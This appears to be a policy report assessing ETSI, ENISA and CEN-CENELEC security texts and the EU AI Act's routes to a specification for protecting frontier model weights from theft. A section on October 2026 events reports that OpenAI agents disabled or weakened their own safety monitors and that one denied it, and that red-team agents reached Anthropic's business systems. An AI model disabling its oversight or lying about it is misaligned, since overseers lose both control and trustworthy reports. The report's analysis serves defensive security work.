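If A and B used ENISA's 2020 catalogue, they would produce the same list of threats, with model disclosure, insiders and careless handling marked as relevant. They would not learn from the catalogue whether their defences were sufficient.

ENISA's catalogue does describe who might want the weights, including states that search AI systems for vulnerabilities to gather intelligence and companies that attack rivals to win market share. Its example of a malicious insider is less helpful because that person steals or sabotages a dataset, so an assessor would have to extend the example to models. ENISA also warns of leaks in "virtualized high-performance execution environments", a description that fits the rented machines of A and B fairly well. The warning is hard to find because it is in the legal category, under weak analysis of requirements.

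The first layer of the 2023 framework comes closer to distinguishing the two companies. Polemi and Praça divide the infrastructure that hosts an AI system into six blocks, from physical equipment at the bottom to users and procedures at the top, and want all six protected. A locked server room and a short access list would both count as protection. They also tell organisations to consider an attacker's opportunity. A careful risk analysis would therefore record that ten times as many employees have that opportunity at A as at B.

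In the next step, however, Polemi and Praça have organisations choose their controls by a cost-benefit analysis, which determines the risks "the manufacturer is willing to accept". A could therefore measure its risk correctly, accept it and change nothing.

Their second layer assumes that the underlying hardware is trustworthy. It recommends "proper access control", which A and B would both claim to have.

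### Scores on the six items

This table compares the documents more broadly, on the six items that a specification for frontier models should cover. "Yes" would mean that a specification could adopt the document's wording unchanged. "Partly" means that the document covers the subject but leaves the decisive point open.

| Item | EN 304 223 (ETSI) | 2020 catalogue (ENISA) | 2023 framework (Polemi and Praça) |
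| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assets covered | Partly. Developers have to keep a "comprehensive inventory", but the provision does not mention copies of the weights. | Partly. The list of assets includes model parameters and trained models, with no duty to find every copy. | Partly. The risk analysis covers all assets within a perimeter that the organisation draws itself. |
| 2. Attackers to withstand | No. The standard names types of attack, such as data poisoning, and no attacker. | Partly. ENISA describes seven types of attacker without stating which of them a developer should stop. | Partly. Organisations study attackers' means, motive and opportunity, then decide for themselves. |
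| 3. Measures exact enough to check | Partly. An assessor can check a hash or a published policy, but can only judge "proportionate protections". | No. The catalogue contains threats and no measures. | No. The framework recommends "proper access control" and refers readers to other catalogues for details. |
| 4. Protections that rise with capability | No. The same 72 provisions apply to a shop's chatbot and a frontier model. | No. ENISA links threats to the stages of a model's life, whatever the model can do. | No. The third layer adds measures by industry, such as health or energy. |
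| 5. Independent testing and evidence | Partly. ETSI requires a security assessment before release and only recommends independent testers. | No. ENISA leaves the search for vulnerabilities to later work on particular systems. | Partly. The framework recommends formal evaluation of equipment such as a server that holds models. |
| 6. Triggers for revision | Partly. A changed setting triggers a new look at the risks, but a breach or a jump in capability does not. | No. ENISA calls the mapping of assets "an ongoing task" and names no occasion for repeating it. | Partly. Polemi and Praça want continual reassessment, without dates or events. |

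No cell in the table is a "yes". Including other documents from the two bodies would improve the results a little, because ETSI's specification for computing platforms has several measures a tester can check, and ENISA's 2021 list of controls includes separation of duties. None of these documents appears to tie protection to what a model can do, so the fourth row would not change.

The second row matters most because the third and fifth depend on it. If testers don't know whether to imitate an amateur or an intelligence service, they can't decide how long to keep trying, and nobody can tell from the test whether a cap of 1 gigabyte a day is too strict or too generous.

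### What Developer A would gain from the standard

EN 304 223 could still help against theft, for example if A had grown quickly, paid little attention to security and now set out to meet every requirement.

A would have to start with an inventory of its assets and their connections. This might well turn up a copy of the weights on a forgotten test server, and an old file-sharing tool that could still reach it. Deleting that copy would probably improve A's security more than a lot of new equipment would.

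A would also publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, so that a researcher who found the test server first would know whom to tell. It would write and rehearse an incident plan. Many intruders spend days searching before they find what they want, and a rehearsed team can lock them out in that time. The plan is unlikely to stop a thief who has already found the file, because copying it takes only 13 minutes.

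The supply-chain provisions would require A to examine the software it builds on, because a tampered library could let an attacker in. They also require due diligence on outside providers, including the cloud company.

The shared list of roles also helps with that company. ETSI counts businesses that deploy a model for others under contract as System Operators, so A's cloud company may have its own duties, such as keeping logs, depending on how much of the work it does. If both companies use the same definitions, they are less likely to each assume the other is keeping the logs and learn only after a theft that neither was.

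Hashes mainly reveal tampering, but they have a small use against theft. If a file on a criminal forum has a matching hash, A knows it is an exact copy of its weights. Changing a single parameter would defeat this check. Records of where training data came from are irrelevant to theft, though they would be useful to A if somebody reported a poisoned website.

B needs all of these things as well. They would make A a better-run company and leave its 400 logins in place.

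### A loss that falls on other people

As a System Operator, A may choose its controls to match its own risk tolerance. EN 304 223 also recommends that companies monitor and review their infrastructure according to "risk appetite". Some invented figures illustrate a possible result.

Suppose B's measures would cost A €40 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If a theft would cost A €500 million in lost business, the measures would save A an average of €20 million a year (4% of €500 million), so A would lose money by adopting them. Now suppose the thief would also do €5 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and other outsiders. The measures would then prevent an average of €220 million a year in total losses, more than five times what they cost.

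A's refusal complies with the standard, even though it is bad for everyone else. A company that chose to count the harm to outsiders would pay €40 million a year for a benefit that mostly went to them, while its competitors kept the money. The cost-benefit analysis in the ENISA framework also lets a company leave out this harm. Better assessors would not correct the problem, because A has done its calculation properly.

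The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already takes a different approach. ENISA's 2020 catalogue explains that the regulation requires stronger security measures when the risk is greater to the people whose data a company holds. The company has to protect those people's rights, and its own loss does not set the level of security. A security rule for frontier models could similarly measure the risk to the people a stolen model might harm. This would be harder because a hospital knows whose records it holds, but nobody knows in advance whom a thief will use a stolen model to attack.

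### Models that never leave the laboratory

Suppose A finishes training its model in March and starts selling it in September. The weights are as easy to steal in April as in October, and a thief might prefer April, when nobody outside A has yet prepared for what the model can do.

It is not entirely clear whether EN 304 223 covers those months. In its scope statement, ETSI writes that the standard "is not designed for academics" who build and test AI systems only for research, and adds in brackets "which are not going to be deployed". A company's staff are not normally academics, so the standard probably covers A's unreleased model. But a developer could use the words in brackets to claim an exemption for a model that it never intends to sell.

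The definitions partly close this loophole. A System Operator is an organisation that deploys a model "within their infrastructure", so a model that writes code for A's own engineers is already deployed. End-users include employees, and a strict assessor could argue that A releases the model when it first lets its engineers use it, which would trigger the security testing requirement. An experimental model that only three researchers ever run is harder to classify, as is a half-trained model.

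The provision on weights applies whether or not the model has been released, so if the standard covers A at all, A has to protect its confidential weights starting with the first saved copy. One more sentence in the scope would make clear whether the standard applies. ETSI may never have considered the question, since few of the organisations it had in mind would keep a valuable model internal for six months.

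### Three events of October 2026

No provision in EN 304 223 mentions insiders, physical access to buildings and machines, or a model that acts against its own safeguards. In October 2026, all three issues arose at two leading developers, along with the more familiar problem of an intrusion from outside. None of the reports describes a theft of weights.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports a claim by the security startup Cathedral that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Anthropic confirmed limited access but disputed how serious it was, and said the agents never reached its model weights.

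EN 304 223 requires a published policy for handling vulnerability reports. Chowdhary reports that Cathedral carried out its test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, although Anthropic says that the startup did not disclose all of its testing. The standard also requires due diligence when a developer "chooses to work with an external provider". Read literally, this includes the supplier of a personnel database. But the provision belongs to a principle on the design of AI systems, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it does not cover personnel software.

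That software is still useful to a thief because it could reveal which 400 people at A have access to the weights, what they earn and who is about to leave.

Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights. The charge is unproven, and a microphone records conversations, which may contain valuable research ideas but not a terabyte of model weights.

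EN 304 223 does not cover the remaining parts of the case, the employee and the room. Its closest provision is a recommendation to encourage staff to report security risks in AI systems. ENISA's 2020 catalogue covers more, with entries on insiders and a category of physical attacks that includes hardware theft and unauthorised access to hardware. The gap in the standard is the more worrying one for B. A fast portable drive can take in a gigabyte a second, so an employee who could plug one into the right machine would have the weights in about 17 minutes, regardless of the cap. B could meet every requirement of EN 304 223 without having checked whether an employee could do this.

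OpenAI also reported that two of its AI agents had disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them, and that one then denied it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

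In ETSI's definitions, a model is something that attackers manipulate, and all seven types of attacker in ENISA's catalogue are people or organisations. Neither document therefore prompts a developer to ask what its own model might do with the access that model has. At B, an agent that could reach the isolated machines would in effect be a 41st user with access, but it would not appear on a list of people.

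Three provisions of EN 304 223 would still help a determined assessor. One limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, so a coding agent should not be able to change its own monitor. Another requires companies that rely on human oversight to maintain the technical measures that support it, and a company arguably fails to do so if an agent can switch off the monitor. The third recommends analysing logs for "unexpected behaviour", although its examples are data drift and poisoning. B's cap would also work against an agent if the agent could not change the setting.

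A developer that modelled only the attacks named in EN 304 223 would have prepared for none of these incidents, so the omissions matter in practice. But three incidents at two companies are too few to show how common such events are, and the companies that disclose them may not be the ones that have the most.

### If a baseline was never meant to do this

The best defence of the European documents is that this test holds them to too high a standard. A rule that separated A from B would have to mention staff numbers and limits on outgoing data, and it would be meaningless to the thousands of companies that have no secret weights. On this view, a baseline written for all those companies should not be faulted for failing to stop an intelligence service.

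This defence is largely right. A small company has little use for attacker tiers or for protections that increase with capability, so the defence fully answers the complaint that the standard lacks them.

The need to suit small companies does not excuse every gap in ETSI's standard. Small companies also have disloyal employees and unlocked server rooms, and ETSI could have covered both in two short provisions. The UK's draft contained a requirement to *adopt* appropriate access controls, which would have suited a shop as well as a laboratory. ETSI could also have used the clause on risk tolerance to ask companies to consider harm to outsiders, without prescribing any measures.

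If EN 304 223 is only a baseline and was never meant to establish whether a frontier model's weights are safe from theft, conformity with it is not evidence that they are. A could truthfully advertise that it meets the standard, and a customer, insurer or regulator should treat this as information about A's general security practices. A developer would be inconsistent if it defended the standard as only a baseline when critics found it weak, then presented a certificate as proof that its weights are secure.

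A specification for frontier models could therefore adopt EN 304 223's provisions on inventories, vulnerability reports, incident plans and roles by reference. Its own text could begin with the attackers that A and B have to stop.

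## Force under the AI Act and routes to a frontier specification

Anyone can write a text that names the attackers Developer A and Developer B have to stop, but whether it would help either company with the Commission depends on who wrote it and who requested it. A provider that follows EN 304 223 or ENISA's guidance today can offer that to the Commission as evidence, but it is not presumed to have met its duty under Article 55.

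### The request that left out ETSI

A standard the Commission has requested gains legal effect only after passing a review, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. Commission representatives observe the drafting. After the standards bodies publish the text, the Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the Official Journal only if it complies.

The Commission sent its first standardisation request for the AI Act in May 2023 and replaced it two years later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is addressed to CEN and CENELEC, but not to ETSI. It requires them to try to cooperate with ETSI, to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, notably on cybersecurity and testing, and to report to the Commission on how they have done so. Wording from EN 304 223 could therefore end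 up in a harmonised standard, but the EN itself is not a response to this request.

The Commission chose to leave ETSI out of its request for AI standards. According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, the Commission's earlier plans included CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, but its draft request of December 2022 covered only CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has no general objection to ETSI, since its *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which supports the Cyber Resilience Act, names all three bodies. A future request on AI could also include ETSI.

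The Commission's request for AI standards covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure or as a safety component of a product, rather than the duties of companies that provide systemic-risk models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, confirms that the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code of Practice first.

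It is unclear whether the Commission may indefinitely put off requesting standards for general-purpose models. The 2024 Act required it to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay", including, "as applicable", for the duties on these models. The Digital Omnibus then amended the paragraph containing that requirement. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that legislators may have replaced either the first subparagraph or the whole paragraph. If they replaced the whole paragraph, the explicit duty to request standards for general-purpose models has gone.

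The Commission has not cited EN 304 223 in support of the AI Act, and could hardly have done so without a standardisation request. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published only one standard, on quality management, under the Commission's request to them.

### The draft standard for high-risk systems

prEN 18282 is the draft standard for the cybersecurity item in the request. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after that stage was due, and expects to publish it on 12 January 2027. The Commission's request expires less than seven weeks later, on 28 February 2027, so another long delay might require an extension. CEN and CENELEC had already announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development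 of Standards* (2025).

Companies can probably cope with some delay in the standards. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The draft takes a provider through a series of steps. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The measures cover five problems:

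- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to cause mistakes;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

For each of them, the draft has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It also has a clause on testing, with sections on what the attacker is assumed to know, red teaming and acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria are an advance for anyone who has to assess a system, because EN 304 223 has no pass mark for its tests.

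However, it would do little about Developer A's 400 logins. CEN-CENELEC excludes conventional cybersecurity for the underlying infrastructure, where most ordinary thefts would start. The introduction also gives the aim as resilience against "unauthorized third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Someone who copies the weights alters none of these, and an employee with a valid login is arguably not an unauthorised third party. The confidentiality clauses come closest to covering theft, but because the document is confined to AI-specific weaknesses, they probably deal mainly with attacks such as model inversion.

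A frontier developer may still use prEN 18282 voluntarily, since its drafters say it can also apply to systems that are not high-risk. But they wrote it to support Article 15(5), which covers high-risk systems, so it would give no presumption of conformity under Article 55 even if it were cited in the Official Journal.

### What a provider can show instead

Without a harmonised standard, the provider of a systemic-risk model can show compliance in two ways. It can rely on the Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, or it can demonstrate "alternative adequate means". The table shows how much each kind of document helps the provider show compliance in December 2026.

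| Document | Available for systemic-risk models? | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | No | Presumption of conformity |
| Common specification written by the Commission | No | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of Practice | Yes | Recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| EN 304 223 | Yes | Evidence that the Commission may find insufficient |
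| ENISA guidance | Yes | Evidence that the Commission may find insufficient |

In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and as granting no presumption of conformity. (The recital refers providers to Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, but presumably means Article 55(2).) The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which the Commission could have used to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign it.

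A provider that has not signed may draw on almost any source. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that providers who ignore harmonised standards can interpret the law with the help of books, guides or legal opinions. EN 304 223 should carry more weight than most such material because national standards bodies across Europe voted for it.

Suppose Developer B has not signed the Code and the Commission asks how it protects its model. B could organise the first half of its answer around EN 304 223, with an inventory, a tested incident plan, a vulnerability policy and checks on its suppliers. ENISA's 2020 catalogue would help it show that it had considered the threats a careful company would. B would have to supply the second half itself, naming the attackers it means to stop, explaining the cap of 1 gigabyte a day and reporting what happened when an outside team tried to copy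 the weights. Developer A could submit an equally good first half, and an official would then ask about the 400 logins.

Failing the standard is much stronger evidence about a company's security than meeting it. The minimum was written with small companies in mind, so a developer that fell short of it would struggle to call its security "adequate" for one of the most capable models in the world.

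### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's powers include requesting information, having a model recalled, and imposing fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says that officials first discuss compliance with a company and use formal powers if those talks do not achieve enough. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts reports a decision on how much cybersecurity is "adequate".

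A fine could change the calculation that led Developer A to reject better protection. In the invented figures from earlier, B's measures would have cost A €20 million a year more than they saved. If A's turnover is €2 billion, the largest possible fine is €60 million, and A would need to expect that fine once every three years for the measures to break even. If its turnover is €20 billion, the largest possible fine is €600 million, and A would need to expect it only once every thirty years. Losing the European market could cost A more than either fine.

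All this assumes that the Commission can show that A's protection is inadequate. It may conclude this without a written specification, but A would contest the conclusion, and the Commission would have to argue from first principles about matters on which even RAND's experts disagreed.

### What the Action Plan asks of ENISA

The Commission's Action Plan of July 2026 gives ENISA a good deal of work on AI. The main tasks with dates are these:

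| ENISA's task | Due | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI in security work | From the third quarter of 2026 | Help organisations defend themselves |
| Better handling of vulnerabilities, with the Commission, member states and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | Cope with flaws that AI finds quickly |
| Blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, which the Commission leads | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Help European organisations obtain such models |
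| Secure testing platform, with the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Test how well AI performs in security work |
| Pilot campaign for critical open-source software | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Fix flaws in widely used code |

ENISA must also update its cybersecurity skills framework and support a competition to develop AI that helps repair vulnerabilities. The European Commission does not ask ENISA to specify how a frontier developer should protect its weights.

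Two of the tasks are less relevant to that subject than they sound. The access blueprint should contain "security criteria", but these are meant to keep outside organisations' access from creating undue risk, and the Commission says the blueprint will not impose new obligations on providers. The testing platform is not meant for checking whether models comply with the AI Act.

The Commission's separate promise in the plan to propose criteria for the outside evaluators who examine models under the Code may be more useful. These evaluators mainly assess what a model can do and how well its provider limits the risks. The Commission could add criteria for testers who try to steal the weights, but it has not said it will.

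As of December 2026, ENISA has few visible results. The European Commission's summary page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November, still describes the blueprint and the platform as future work and lists no finished ENISA products. Both are due by the end of the year, so ENISA and its partners are not yet late. Uuk adds that the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on the plan on 16 November.

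### How a code for smart devices became law

ETSI's baseline for connected consumer devices shows how influential a voluntary text can become. Like EN 304 223, it began as a British code of practice.

| Step | Consumer devices | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK code of practice | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI Technical Specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
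| Test specification | August 2021 | No sign of publication by December 2026 |
| Binding UK law based on the text | Passed December 2022, in force April 2024 | None |

The rules for devices took five and a half years to go from a code to binding law. At the same pace, rules based on the AI code would take effect in mid-2030.

The UK's product security law took up the subjects of three of the British code's 13 guidelines. Manufacturers may not ship devices with a universal default password, must publish a way to report security problems, and must state how long they will supply security updates. A tester can check all three requirements with little room for dispute, and manufacturers can comply by meeting named provisions of ETSI's standard.

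If a legislator chose provisions from EN 304 223 in the same way, the duties to publish a vulnerability policy and to release hashes would be easy to adopt. The requirement for "proportionate protections" for weights would need rewriting first. The precedent therefore suggests that the clearest provisions become law, whether or not they matter most.

ETSI's standard did not become the main route to compliance within the EU either. By the time cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment took effect in August 2025, the Commission had cited a newer series from CEN and CENELEC, EN 18031, as the harmonised standards.

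The analogy with frontier models also fails in several ways. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, largely by trying common default passwords. Banning such passwords helps a lot even if some manufacturers ignore the ban, because each secure device is one fewer for the attacker to use. With a frontier model, a single theft is enough, and the thief may work for a government.

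Testing differs as well. A laboratory can buy a smart doorbell and examine it without the maker's help, but it needs a developer's permission to test a data centre. There are also thousands of device makers and only a handful of frontier developers, so assessors will have few cases from which to build a common practice.

Britain had a standard and a test method for devices before it had a law, whereas frontier developers have been under a legal duty since August 2025 and still have no specification.

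### The routes compared

The times below are rough estimates from similar work in the past, counted from the decision to start.

| Route | Who could start it | Likely time | What a provider would gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETSI tier for frontier models | Four ETSI members, with the committee's agreement | One to two years | Better evidence |
| Harmonised standard for general-purpose models | The Commission | Two to four years or more | Presumption of conformity |
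| Revised Code | The AI Office | About a year | Recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| Commission guidance on the present Code | The Commission | Under a year | A clearer idea of what officials expect |
| ENISA guidance | ENISA, or the Commission by asking for it | About a year | Better evidence |
| EU certification scheme | The Commission, which asks ENISA for a draft | Four years or more | A certificate, but no presumption under Article 55 |

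#### An ETSI tier on top of the baseline

ETSI could leave EN 304 223 unchanged and publish a separate specification only for frontier developers. It did something similar for devices in 2022, when it published a specification for home gateways (the routers that connect a household to the internet) that builds on its general device standard, which was then less than two years old. The frontier specification could keep the EN's inventory and incident plans and add a named class of attacker, a limit on access to decrypted weights and a test.

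A Technical Specification requires only the ETSI committee's approval. Its drafters could start from RAND's five levels and the draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. A later vote could turn the specification into a European Standard, as happened to the baseline after eight months.

An ETSI specification would rely on frontier developers to help write requirements that apply to them, because few other organisations know how to protect a frontier model's weights. Developers might argue for a limit that suits their present staff numbers, but ETSI would lose much of the expertise if it excluded them. The specification would also have no special legal effect, so a developer could ignore it unless a customer, an insurer or the AI Office took an interest.

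#### A request for a harmonised standard

Only this route leads to a presumption of conformity, which would move the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission.

A request would also be useful if it failed, because the European Commission could then adopt common specifications itself. Article 41 of the AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to these specifications, although the Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". The Commission may adopt them only if it has first requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsatisfactory. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time. The Commission has made no request for general-purpose models, so it cannot use this power for them.

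The obvious objection is that standards take a long time to produce. The first standard under the AI Act came out three years and five months after the original request. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the first took 21 months, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. But that standard sets out general principles, and a specification for weights would need the level of detail planned for the standards on particular products, which are still to come.

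The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The Commission's October proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Model weight security could be both, and wider use of outside specifications might let a text like the SL5 draft into the process. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to the proposal.

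There are two less obvious drawbacks. In its existing request, the European Commission defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. If it used the same definition again, drafters would have grounds to leave out the strongest defences against states, some of which nobody has built. Under the existing request, a clause that merely refers to another standard also cannot claim to cover the legal requirements that standard addresses. A harmonised text under the same terms could not merely refer to EN 304 223 for inventories and incident plans and claim to cover the related legal requirements.

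The other drawback is that Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published". If industry secured a weak standard, it could displace a stricter Code. Outsiders would need to see the drafting to prevent that, and the process is not very open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the lack of openness was still a complaint in November.

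#### A revised Code or guidance on the present one

The first Code took just over nine months to write, from the opening meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025. Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes, especially as standards emerge, so the Office can start a revision without a new law. The Code already has headings for most of what a frontier specification would need. Drafters could set a minimum for the Security Goal, add a numerical limit on access to weights, and require an outside team to test the resulting security.

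Guidance would be quicker still, and the European Commission's published study of Commitment 8 is a model for it. The study interprets each measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into priorities and a checklist. A study of Commitment 6 could explain when "as appropriate" makes confidential computing necessary, or when "other expected threat actors" include states. It could not add a limit of 20 people, because interpretation has to stay within the text.

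A weakness of both options is that the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and stricter security terms might lead other companies to leave. Companies outside the Code would still have to show the Commission that their protection is adequate, and officials would probably judge it with the Code in mind. But each case would take up the AI Office's time, and the company could insist that its own methods were as good.

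#### ENISA guidance or a certification scheme

ENISA already has the power to issue guidelines, and its own advisers have asked for a practical guide and separate baselines. But it has not been instructed to produce them, and the advisers say it has too few specialists. A guide from ENISA would reach national authorities more easily than one from ETSI, but it would have no more legal force.

Certification is attractive because EU law already grades it by attacker capability. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the "substantial" level is aimed at attackers with limited skills and resources, and the "high" level at attackers with significant ones. This grading is cruder than RAND's five levels, but EN 304 223 has no such grading. Certification would also give independent assessors a formal role.

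The Commission has been slow to adopt cybersecurity certification schemes. It asked for the first, on the security of IT products, in July 2019 and adopted it in January 2024. It had still not adopted a scheme for cloud services five years after asking for one. A certificate would also have limited legal effect. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 42 ties the presumption of conformity from cybersecurity certification to high-risk systems, so legislators would have to amend the Act before a certificate could give a frontier model the same presumption.

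#### An order of work

The Commission's guidance on Commitment 6 should come first, because it is quick and addresses the companies that have signed. Work on an ETSI tier could start at the same time and supply the exact figures and test methods that guidance cannot. The AI Office could then use the ETSI text when it revises the Code. The same small group of experts would be needed for all of these texts, which is a reason to have each build on the last instead of commissioning rival ones.

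The right time to request a harmonised standard is harder to judge. The Commission reasonably wants to test the Code first, since a premature standard could fix the wrong limit for years. But waiting also delays the fallback, a common specification. On the estimates above, a standard requested in early 2027 would arrive between 2029 and 2031 at best, while Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 at short notice by 2028 or 2029.
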